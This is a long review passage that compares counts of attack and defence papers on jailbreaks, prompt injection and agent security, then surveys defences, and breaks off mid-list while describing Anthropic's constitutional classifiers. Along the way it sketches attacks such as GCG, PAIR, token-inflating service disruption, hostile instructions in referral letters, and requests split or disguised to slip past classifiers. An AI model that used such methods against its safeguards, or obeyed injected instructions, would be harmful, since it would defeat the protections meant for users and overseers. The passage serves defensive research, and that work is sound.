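Computer scientists have written far more about adversarial prompting than medical researchers have. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 932 security papers on language models from the preprint server arXiv and found attacks on finished models in 863 of them. In medicine, Chang and colleagues found 13 studies that used adversarial prompts.

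Of the 863 papers, 45 date from 2023, 194 from 2024, 365 from 2025 and 259 from 2026. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it accessed its source on 10 April 2026, so the 2026 figure probably covers little more than three months.

### The audit of 932 papers

The 932 papers came from a public database kept by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models. The database concentrates on attacks and vulnerabilities, and Promptfoo does not publish its rules for including a paper. Iyer and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and list every named attack, skipping defences and attacks on a model's training. The audit therefore can't show the ratio of attack papers to defence papers, although some of the papers probably propose defences and name the attacks they tested.

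Gemini returned 6,366 mentions of attacks, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging different names for the same one. For example, GCG, a well-known automatic search for text that defeats safety training, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

An expert reread 13 of the papers to check the extraction. All 76 attacks Gemini had listed were genuine, but it had missed nine lesser-known ones. Gemini also sorted most of the attacks into categories, and reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 92% correct.

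| Category | Papers that mention it | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 1,350 |
| Methods for generating attacks | 606 | 492 |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 267 |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 84 |
| Service disruption | 49 | 103 |
| Manipulating how the model generates text | 44 | 62 |

A paper counts in every category it mentions, even if it only cites somebody else's jailbreak, so the 712 papers all discuss jailbreaks but do not all study them. Iyer and colleagues also use "prompt injection" only for instructions in outside material, such as the hospital's referral letters, and count much of what others call direct injection as jailbreaking. Even so, the literature clearly leans towards jailbreaks, though a little less than it did. Attacks that aim at harmful output fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in papers from the second half of 2023 to 74% in those from 2026,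 while attacks that take over a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

The database is far from complete. Iyer and colleagues compared it with the reference list of *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security. The database contained only eight of the 26 attack papers on that list that were within its scope. If it missed papers at the same rate throughout, the true total would be nearly 3,000. That estimate is very rough, because 26 papers are a small sample and the database may be weaker on agents than on jailbreaks. But even this incomplete database lists several hundred papers a year, which is enough to show that computer scientists do not neglect the subject.

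### Attacks that no benchmark tests

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models or defences. Iyer and colleagues drew a 24-cell grid to find out which attacks the public benchmarks cover. The four rows are the attacker's targets: harmful output, unauthorised actions, stolen information and disruption of the service. The six columns are the protections an attack gets around, such as the ranking of instructions, the safety training or the filter on incoming text.

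Three large benchmarks together cover at most six of the grid's 24 cells, and two of those cells only partly. HarmBench tests 18 attack methods against 510 harmful behaviours, InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect injection against agents with tools, and AgentDojo has 629 test cases in simulated working environments. Three more benchmarks, all on jailbreaks, cover no additional cells.

HarmBench covers four of the six cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two, which concern indirect injection that triggers actions or steals information. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks share no cells, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo overlap. A developer who reports good results on HarmBench has therefore tested whether a staff member can coax the assistant into explaining a poison, but not whether a hostile letter can make it take actions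 or leak information.

Standard tests cover only six of the 24 cells, but those six contain 409 of the 507 attack types in the team's classification, or about 80%, so in one respect the gap is smaller than it looks from the cell count. Four of the 18 uncovered cells contain no known attack types. The other 14 contain 98 attack types, and for these cells the audit found published or plausible attacks but no standard test.

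Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of attack types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. For example, one published service disruption attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. All six benchmarks check what the model writes, so none would detect that attack, but a hospital would notice if summaries arrived hours late or its bill multiplied.

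The individual cells are less reliable than the overall pattern. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection contains no attack types, even though two benchmarks test for it. The team calls this a gap in its collection, but it may instead be a result of the sorting, which put 45 of the 49 types of indirect injection under unauthorised actions.

### Jailbreaks

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, searched Google Scholar, arXiv and four other sources for work from 2022 to August 2026. Their search terms included both "jailbreak attack" and "jailbreak defense", and they followed citations from earlier surveys. They found 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. After they removed duplicates and work outside their scope, 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences remained, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The claim that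 few remedies exist is therefore false if taken literally, since there are 63 defences against jailbreaks alone.

The ratio fell because screening removed 57% of the attack candidates but only 28% of the defence candidates. Mia and colleagues do not break down the reasons for these removals. Duplicates may have been more common among attacks, which would be consistent with GCG having 29 names. The scope also excluded some attack papers, since the team counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety rule. A paper about a letter that made the hospital's assistant mark a routine case as urgent would not qualify, because the letter would misdirect a permitted task without breaking such a rule.

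Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, instead counted the papers that existing reviews cite. Four of these reviews are surveys of attacks and safeguards for language models, with attack-to-defence ratios of 0.81, 1.77, 2.18 and 5.13. Together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, the same 1.8 to 1 ratio that Mia and colleagues found. The same papers probably appear in several of the collections, which makes the match weaker confirmation.

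The lowest and highest of the four ratios come from surveys of the same subject in the same year. *Prompt-Based Jailbreaking of Leading LLM Chatbots* (2026) cites 25 attack papers and 31 defence papers, while *Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) cites 41 and eight. Both subtitles mention attacks and defences. The survey writers' choices probably explain most of the sixfold difference between the ratios, and Zhang's labelling may explain some, but the state of the field cannot account for a gap that large. Reading only one of the surveys would give a badly distorted idea of the balance.

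### AI security as a whole

Zhang's main figure, 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper, covers much more than prompts. Zhang labelled each paper cited in 16 SoKs on AI security and privacy as attack, defence or other, then removed duplicates, which left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Only one of the SoKs is about jailbreaks. Most deal with subjects such as speech recognition, facial recognition and federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data.

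Two SoKs have a large effect on this figure. One covers attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, and cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. The other covers mathematically certified robustness, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 lists contain 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Without the first SoK the ratio would be 1.1 to 1, and without the second it would be 1.9 to 1.

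Zhang also reports an average ratio of 2.15 over 15 further surveys, which include the four on language models. Averaging ratios in this way tends to overstate the proportion of attack papers. For example, if one survey cites 50 attack papers and ten defence papers, and another cites ten and 50, their ratios of 5 and 0.2 average 2.6, although together they cite 60 papers of each kind. Added together, the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys come to 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.7 to 1. The 15 surveys also exclude one on machine unlearning (methods for making a model forget data), for which Zhang lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it would lower the combined ratio to about 1.45 to 1.

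Attacks still outnumber defences on any of these calculations, and in 12 of the 16 SoKs in Zhang's appendix. Zhang's claim that the field produces more attack research therefore holds for the reviews in the sample. The size of the imbalance is much less certain, and Zhang acknowledges that the figures may reflect how reviewers represent the field more than what it produces.

### Prompt injection and agents

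*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers up to 20 October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. It excludes papers on jailbreaking agents. Twenty of the 37 attack papers deal with indirect injection, so researchers give plenty of attention to the kind of attack that the prompting guides tend to leave out.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agents from 2023 to October 2025 and counted 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviews 50 papers on open agent systems, including 11 on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 on benchmarks. These numbers are too small to mean much on their own, but they are consistent with the two larger counts.

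The balance looks similar for robots and vehicles that run on language models or related models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 15 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Defences | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 |

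Many of the defences in this collection have little to do with adversarial prompting. Some detect that a robot has dropped an object or is about to fail, whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues classify 22 of the 61 defences as adjacent to their subject, but only three of the 58 attacks. The core records include 50 attacks and 36 defences.

The balance between attacks and defences also varies between parts of a robot. Defences concentrate on the last stages, where software checks an action before the robot carries it out. The interfaces for actions and tools have 46 defence records and 29 attack records. The stage where users give instructions in ordinary language, which is closest to adversarial prompting, has 15 attack records and eight defence records, a ratio close to the one for jailbreaks. The category for retrieved documents and long-term memory, through which a hostile letter would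 enter, has only two of each.

### Why the ratios differ

The ratio of attacks to defences can reverse depending on what is counted. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) searched mainly for attacks on agents, but found 284 attacks and 452 safeguards in 98 sources. They merged attacks that differed only in wording, in the model attacked or in the attacker's goal, and could count hostile instructions in an email, a web page and a document as one attack. They took safeguards from attack papers and governance proposals as well as defence papers, and counted each control that a source presented as distinct. An attack paper that recommended a filter, an approval step and an activity log could therefore add one attack and three safeguards.

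Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Someone had tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of these cases (42%). Their total of 452 is good evidence that researchers have many ideas for protecting agents, but weak evidence of how well agents are protected.

| Collection | What it counts | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
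| Mia and colleagues, before screening | Candidate studies or methods on jailbreaks | 271 | 88 | 3.08 |
| Mia and colleagues, after screening | Distinct jailbreak attacks and defences | 116 | 63 | 1.84 |
| Zhang, four language-model surveys added up | Cited papers | 156 | 86 | 1.81 |
| Zhang, 16 SoKs | Cited papers on AI security, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Liu and colleagues | Records on robots and similar agents | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |
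| *Clawed and Dangerous* | Papers on open agent systems | 11 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | Papers on prompt injection | 37 | 41 | 0.90 |
| Kim and colleagues | Methods for agents | 51 | 60 | 0.85 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Attacks and safeguards for agents | 284 | 452 | 0.63 |

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies partly because the collections cover different topics. In the table, the screened jailbreak collections have nearly two attack papers for each defence paper, while the collections on injection and agents have about one. The ratio can shift further when the topic is narrower. Zhang counted 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers in *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, an SoK that reviews one type of defence. It cites many papers on guardrails because that is its topic, just as an SoK on one type of attack cites many papers on that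 attack, so neither reference list is a fair sample of the field.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also depends on where they appear. In Zhang's 16 SoKs, security conferences and journals account for 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences (2.1 to 1), while AI conferences and journals account for 332 on attacks and 297 on defences (1.1 to 1). At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, defence papers outnumbered attack papers. A reviewer who searched only security conferences would therefore find a much larger imbalance than one who searched AI conferences.

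The balance can change quickly in a young field. Liu and colleagues count 28 attack records and 38 defence records up to the end of 2025, but 30 and 23 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. A reviewer who stopped counting in December 2025 would have reported a clear lead for defences. Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both stopped in October 2025, so their counts could look different today. Citation counts lag even further behind because reviews take a long time to write and publish. Zhang finds a gap between attack and defence papers that widens from 2017 to 2022 and narrows afterwards, but warns that the narrowing probably reflects this delay.

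Finally, the counts depend on what each reviewer classes as an attack. Zhang labels a paper by its main contribution and leaves it out if neither attack nor defence dominates. Kim and colleagues leave 17 of their 128 papers out of both totals, because these cover both attacks and defences or present case studies without a new method. Zhang also counts tools for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a model, although their users may be protecting their own privacy. Across a whole review, a decision like this can move dozens of papers from one total to the other.

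For jailbreaks, attack papers probably outnumber defence papers by somewhat less than two to one. For prompt injection and agents the numbers are roughly equal, so these counts do not support a claim that researchers there produce many more attacks than defences. Equal numbers would not mean that defenders are keeping up, because one attack can defeat many defences, though a good defence could also stop many attacks.

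### Why these totals do not measure the research gap

The ratio of papers on prompt writing to papers on attacks changes almost twentyfold with the choice of end date. Dividing the 1,565 papers in *The Prompt Report* by the 863 papers from the audit gives 1.8. But Schulhoff and colleagues did most of their searching in February 2024, and only 45 of the 863 papers date from before 2024. Dividing by those 45 gives 35.

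Even if the dates matched, the division would not be meaningful, because the 1,565 papers are too broad a count and include attack papers. The 863 come from a database that missed most of the attack papers in the only reference list anyone checked, and they include any paper that mentioned an attack.

The other totals are no better as divisors. Most of Zhang's 644 attack papers come from reviews of subjects other than prompting. Mia and colleagues list 116 attack methods, not papers, and a method may appear in many papers or be one of several in the same paper. Wang and colleagues' count of 37 attack papers is cleaner, but it leaves out jailbreaks, the largest part of the subject.

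A usable comparison would need matching searches, a sample of the results labelled by hand, and a rule for papers that belong to both subjects, such as a study of how to word an attack detector's prompt.

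## Reasons given for the imbalance

Professional users, especially doctors, get much more advice on writing prompts than warnings about attacks, and jailbreak researchers have published more attacks than defences. These two imbalances may have different causes. Fear of lawsuits, for example, could help explain a shortage of attack research if it deters people from attacking models, but it would make the surplus of attacks over defences harder to explain.

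### Why prompt-writing guidance came first

One explanation is that prompt writing is the older subject, but its head start was short. Researchers identified prompt injection soon after developers exposed language models to untrusted input, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026). *Physician awareness of, interest in, and current use of artificial intelligence* dates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT to November 2022. Prompt injection already had a name by then, so the term predates guides for doctors on prompting ChatGPT.

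The way doctors used these models is a better explanation for the gap than the dates. Prompt injection mattered little to a doctor who typed questions into ChatGPT in 2023, and became relevant only when software began adding letters and other documents to the prompt. This explanation is inferred from how the attack works, and nobody has tested it.

Advice on prompts also has an immediate benefit. A reader can reword a question and get a better answer within seconds, but may never notice an attack that failed because of a warning. *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* surveyed 146 physicians at a hospital in Oman in late 2024. It found that 70.5% had used language models, mostly for education and research, and 87.0% were willing to take training in AI. The physicians' ethical concerns centred on reliability, accuracy and privacy. These answers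 suggest a ready audience for practical advice, but they do not establish why guide writers left out attacks.

There is some experimental evidence that users overlook the harm. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and asked people before and after a set of tasks how willing they were to delegate such work. The tasks contained six types of attack, which the agents often failed to resist. Willingness did not change significantly for any type, and the paper suggests that participants may not have noticed the attacks. People who do not notice an attack are unlikely to look for advice on preventing one.

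Ease of measurement may also have contributed to the imbalance. By May 2024 a PubMed search for "ChatGPT" returned more than 3,000 results, and many of these papers tested whether the model could pass medical exams or help with diagnosis. Exams come with answer keys, so researchers can score a model without having to define an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) similarly argues that incentives in AI research as a whole favour small gains on summary performance measures. It adds that, by some counts, research on attacks and defences made up less than 1% of academic work on AI. That figure covers all machine learning, so it does not show how the amount of research on attacks compares with the amount on prompt writing.

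But attack success rates are also easy to report. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* complains that jailbreaks have become a new ImageNet competition, referring to the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for years. Ease of measurement can therefore explain why medical researchers published so many exam results, but not why they published so few attack results. They may have published more exam results because medicine already had exams but no similar collection of hostile letters to test models with.

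Finally, doctors may not see the attack research that exists. Only four of the 13 medical attack studies that Chang and colleagues found were in journals, and Zhang draws much of the wider literature from computer science conferences such as USENIX Security and NeurIPS. *Organizational preparedness for the use of large language models in pathology informatics* warns that language models develop faster than journals publish, so clinicians may need preprint servers, blogs and social media to keep up. None of these authors measured how much attack research PubMed misses, so the amount can only be inferred. Poor coverage could explain why medical reviewers overlooked attacks, but not why medical researchers ran so few attack tests before 2024.

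### Surveys of awareness

Practitioners' lack of concern about attacks predates ChatGPT. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and nine believed that techniques they already used worked as defences. These interviews concerned attacks on machine learning in general and took place before anyone had named prompt injection.

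Knowledge of security appears to make people more concerned about attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

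The second of these results is very weak. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed only 12 people, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if no link exists. For education and work experience in security, the probabilities were 0.017 and 0.035, below the usual limit of 0.05. For machine learning, they were 0.101 and 0.056. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to support a contrast between the two professions. The team also ran six such tests, and a common correction divides the limit by the number of tests. This lowers the limit to about 0.008, and both security results are above it.

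Security specialists know about prompt injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) notes that the 2025 OWASP list of risks ranks it first. In a survey by the software company Harness, 75% of respondents agreed that threats to AI applications were entirely new to them because they had never had to think about prompt injection in traditional software. Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* describes what is probably the same survey, of 500 security practitioners and decision-makers, and puts prompt injection first among the types of attack, at 76%. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The question that produced the 75% figure also assumes that respondents know what prompt injection is, so the answers cannot measure awareness.

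Much less is known about other professions. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 health professionals. Its stated aims cover knowledge, clinical usefulness, safety, bias and oversight, but do not mention attacks. None of the survey results above shows how many clinicians, or developers outside security, have heard of prompt injection.

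A direct question might also get a misleading answer. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a UK survey, asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the user had tried to get the answer anyway, because some users were expected to jailbreak chatbots without realising it. A survey of clinicians could similarly ask whether their software reads text from outsiders and what would happen if that text contained instructions.

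### Legal and account risks for outside testers

People who test models for weaknesses face risks that writers of prompting tips do not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. Under such terms, a company could close a researcher's account without explanation or take legal action. The team knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared.

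US law adds to the uncertainty. Companies can sue people for accessing a computer without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and for getting around technical locks on copyrighted work under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Some companies had promised not to sue security researchers, but the promises mainly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues asked for two broader commitments, a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Both would cover only researchers who followed disclosure rules and avoided harming users. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety.

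The suspensions and the terms of service are documented, but the claim that they discouraged research rests on informal discussions among the team and their colleagues. The team calls this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), repeats the argument. In August 2024 the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) told the US Copyright Office that a letter with many signatories demonstrated a high likelihood of this discouraging effect. The signatures are evidence that many people share the concern, but they do not measure how many studies the signatories abandoned.

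Legal risk probably affected which models researchers attacked more than how many papers they wrote. Longpre and colleagues observed that most of this work used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download Llama and test it on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. Medical researchers had the same option. Iyer and colleagues' audit also found several hundred attack papers a year, which would be unlikely if legal risk were a strong general deterrent.

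Protection for researchers has improved only partly since 2024. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI researchers from Section 1201. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office rejects hacking exemption for AI bias research*, the head of the Copyright Office reasoned that a copyright exemption would not help because the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* is more positive, because the rule clarified that common research techniques do not violate Section 1201. The clarification does not prevent companies from closing researchers' accounts.

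In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties sue them. Adoption is voluntary, and the protection covers only systems the company owns or controls. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its testing network from applicants and decides which of them to commission.

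Even researchers with legal protection can have trouble reporting what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, which it cites for the point that flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. The new study compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. The team built a tool that can send one report to several organisations, which could speed up repairs but does not remove the legal risk of testing.

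### Why attacks are easier to publish than defences

Zhang gives six reasons why researchers publish attacks more readily than defences. The reasons apply to AI security as a whole, and Zhang supports them mainly with examples from published reviews.

| Asymmetry | Attacks | Defences | Zhang's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A known method that works on a new target can count as a new result | A new defence must keep working when attackers adapt | A review describing a surge of privacy attacks after the release of GPT models |
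| Standards of evaluation | One success against one version of a model may be enough | A defence must work across models and attacks without spoiling normal use | Reviews that criticise weak or overly favourable tests |
| Publication | The story is simple: people trusted a system and it failed | A later paper may overturn the claim | A review showing that defences can conflict with one another |
| Arms race | The discovery keeps its prestige after the exploit is outdated | The defence looks like a temporary repair | A review of certified robustness, where guarantees often do not extend to larger models |
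| Cost | Academics can often demonstrate an attack with ordinary equipment | Protection may require new hardware or changes to production systems | Reviews of attacks that use physical measurements or the data exchanged in training |
| Unpublished industry defences | Outsiders publish the weaknesses they find | Companies may keep their protections secret | Reviewers who knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model theft |

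Attacks and defences are evaluated by different standards partly because a single hostile input can prove that an attack works, but no finite number of tests can prove that a defence stops every hostile input. Reviewers cannot remove this difference, but they can ask for realistic attacks. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct training data from the updates a device sends during training. These attacks are often strongest when the device processes one example at a time, whereas a defence has to work under ordinary conditions.

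Rando's complaint supports the point about novelty for jailbreaks. The full post, on ICLR Blogposts, describes a stream of papers that make small changes to known methods, such as a new fictional scenario, and report a success rate a few points higher. Researchers who evaluate models still use the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors. The post is an argument and does not count the marginal papers. Rando also wants to keep a high standard for defences, so the remedy would be fewer marginal attack papers rather than an easier test for defence papers.

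Defences may also be scarce because they are hard to build. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando et al., 2025) argues that security problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve for language models than for earlier systems. It notes that progress was slow even on simple problems, such as resisting tiny changes to an input. If difficulty is the main cause, better rewards for defence research would produce more attempts but not necessarily more defences that work.

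The main quantitative evidence for Zhang's explanation is that attack papers outnumber defence papers by more at security venues (2.10 to 1) than at AI venues (1.12 to 1). All four major security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. Zhang infers that publication norms in security research favour attacks. The ratio varies widely among AI venues, however. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV, both computer vision conferences, while defence papers are more numerous at ICLR, AAAI, NeurIPS and ICML.

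These ratios could reflect reviewers' preferences or authors' choices, since authors may send attack papers to security conferences. The ratios also depend on which topics the SoKs cover. For instance, many of the defence papers in the SoK on certified robustness probably appeared at AI conferences. A better test would compare acceptance rates for attack and defence papers submitted to the same conference, but Zhang does not have those rates.

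Zhang's reasons also fit some kinds of adversarial prompting better than others. A bias towards attacks should affect prompt injection as much as jailbreaks, yet the literature on injection and agents has roughly as many defence papers as attack papers. The difference may arise because an academic team can build a permission check around an agent but cannot easily retrain a commercial model to resist jailbreaks. This is a guess, and nobody has compared the resources each defence needs.

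### Objections to Zhang's conclusion

Zhang concludes that the field should do more to reward defence research. One objection Zhang considers is that a young field should map the threats before it tries to stop them, since early defences may be aimed at the wrong problems. Attack research can also show that a threat is weaker than people believed, as one review did for attacks that reconstruct training data. Zhang accepts the objection for some subjects but replies that researchers have studied others, such as tiny changes to images, for years. An imbalance due only to the field's youth should also have shrunk as the field grew, but this one widened between 2017 and 2022.

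That trend is weak evidence about adversarial prompting, because prompt injection only got its name in 2022. Jailbreaks are a better case for Zhang's reply, since researchers already know that role-play and unusual encodings can work. Agents are newer, so if the objection were right, there should be a large surplus of attack papers on them. The counts are roughly balanced, which is a problem for both the objection and Zhang.

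The other objection is that researchers have proposed enough defences and the difficulty is putting them into use. A defence may slow a system down, cost too much or require changes to the way an organisation works, and more papers would not solve these problems. Zhang largely accepts this and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang replies that protections companies keep private do not help other researchers learn what works.

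Neither side has data on how many published defences organisations have adopted. The closest figure comes from Truong-Le and colleagues, who found that of the attacks and safeguards their sources paired, only 42% of the pairs had been tested against each other. This suggests a shortage of testing, the step between proposing a defence and using it. A hospital choosing a filter for its referral letters would gain more from an independent test of existing filters than from another proposal. By Zhang's account of novelty, however, such a test would be hard to publish because it would contain neither a new attack nor a new defence.

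## How the proposed defences work

The supplier of the hospital's assistant could protect it from hostile letters in five ways. It could word or mark the prompt so that the model treats letters as data. It could filter the model's input and output. It could run several altered copies of each prompt and take the majority result. It could train the model to ignore instructions in letters. Finally, it could restrict what the rest of the software will do, whatever the model writes. Researchers usually run the first tests of their own defences, so other people still need to check the results, especially with adaptive attacks.

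### Wording and marking the prompt

The simplest defence is an extra instruction. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the self-reminder, which is text the developer adds to reinforce the model's safety instructions. Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2023 against jailbreaks that use role play. The hospital's supplier could add a sentence telling the model to ignore any instructions in the letters. This adds only a few tokens to each prompt and works with any model, but it relies on the model giving the reminder more weight than the attacker's text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) consider such warnings insecure against the best attacks, as do Schulhoff and colleagues.

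Delimiters, such as quotation marks around each letter, work only if the model respects them and the attacker cannot imitate them. A structured format also labels each part of the prompt with its source. *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models* (Alzahrani, 2026) compared unlabelled prompts with prompts that had separate fields for the system prompt and the user's message. The share of injections that succeeded fell from 29.3% to 16.1% on GPT-4, from 31.5% to 18.9% on Claude 3 and from 36.2% to 22.4% on LLaMA 2. The labels stopped about four in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

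A developer can also mark the trusted text. Chen, Piet and colleagues mention a proposal to replace command words such as "delete" with coded versions and tell the model to accept only the coded ones. An attacker who does not know the code can write only the ordinary word, which the model should reject. When their paper was written, nobody had built or tested a full version. The defence would also be hard to apply to a summariser, because a passage asking the assistant to leave out an allergy need not contain an unusual command word.

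Another option is to paraphrase incoming text, in the hope of removing the wording an attack depends on. Shaheer, Islam and colleagues (2025) include paraphrasing among the established defences they selected in *Beyond the Benchmark*. It seems risky for referral letters because it could change a dose yet preserve the meaning of a hostile request written in plain English.

Shaheer and colleagues also automated the writing of defensive prompts for small open models. A person writes the first prompt, which asks the small model to reason step by step about whether a text contains an attack. GPT-4o produces variations on it. The team tests each variation against known attacks, shows GPT-4o which classifications were right and wrong, and has it revise the prompt. After several rounds, they keep the prompts that perform best. They report significantly fewer successful attacks and fewer false alarms.

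The search finds prompts that do well on average against a list of published attacks. The team included only the strongest few attacks to save computing time. The prompts may do worse against other attacks.

### Filters on input and output

The crudest filters, or guardrails, look for suspicious phrases. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and blocks text that looks like nonsense. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that such a filter cut the success of GCG, an attack that produces strings of odd characters, to almost zero, but reduced the success of PAIR, an automated attack that writes readable sentences, by only 32%. A hostile passage in ordinary medical prose would not look improbable either.

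Other filters judge meaning. Mia and colleagues describe several that inspect a model's answer before the user sees it:

- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.
- ThinkGuard writes a critique of the answer before classifying it.
- Backtranslation works backwards from the answer to the request that probably produced it, and then assesses the intent of that request.
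- Aligner rewrites an unsafe answer instead of blocking it.

All of these defences need extra computation and act late. If a letter has already caused the assistant to send a record to a stranger, a check on the final answer cannot recall the message. A judge that is itself a language model may also be influenced by the hostile text.

Known-answer detection, which Shaheer and colleagues also tested, checks whether the main model still follows instructions when it is given the suspect letter. The software sends the model the letter along with a small task that has a known answer, such as repeating a code word. If the model doesn't return the code word, something in the letter has probably diverted it. This assumes that an attack will displace the small task, so the check might miss an instruction that only tells the model to omit one more detail from the summary.

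### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a filter. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output as the model wrote it. To train them, the developers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, such as help with chemistry homework, and what is forbidden, such as help with making chemical weapons. A language model generated many artificial examples from these rules, and the developers trained the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

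According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest with rewards, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject.

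*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which dates from January 2026 and was presented at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The team began by looking for weaknesses in the old version. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, and others disguised the answer. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The wide difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that did less damage to the answers.

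The team made three changes:

1. They replaced the separate checks with one "exchange" classifier, which reads the output together with the input. A disguised answer is easier to recognise beside the question that produced it.
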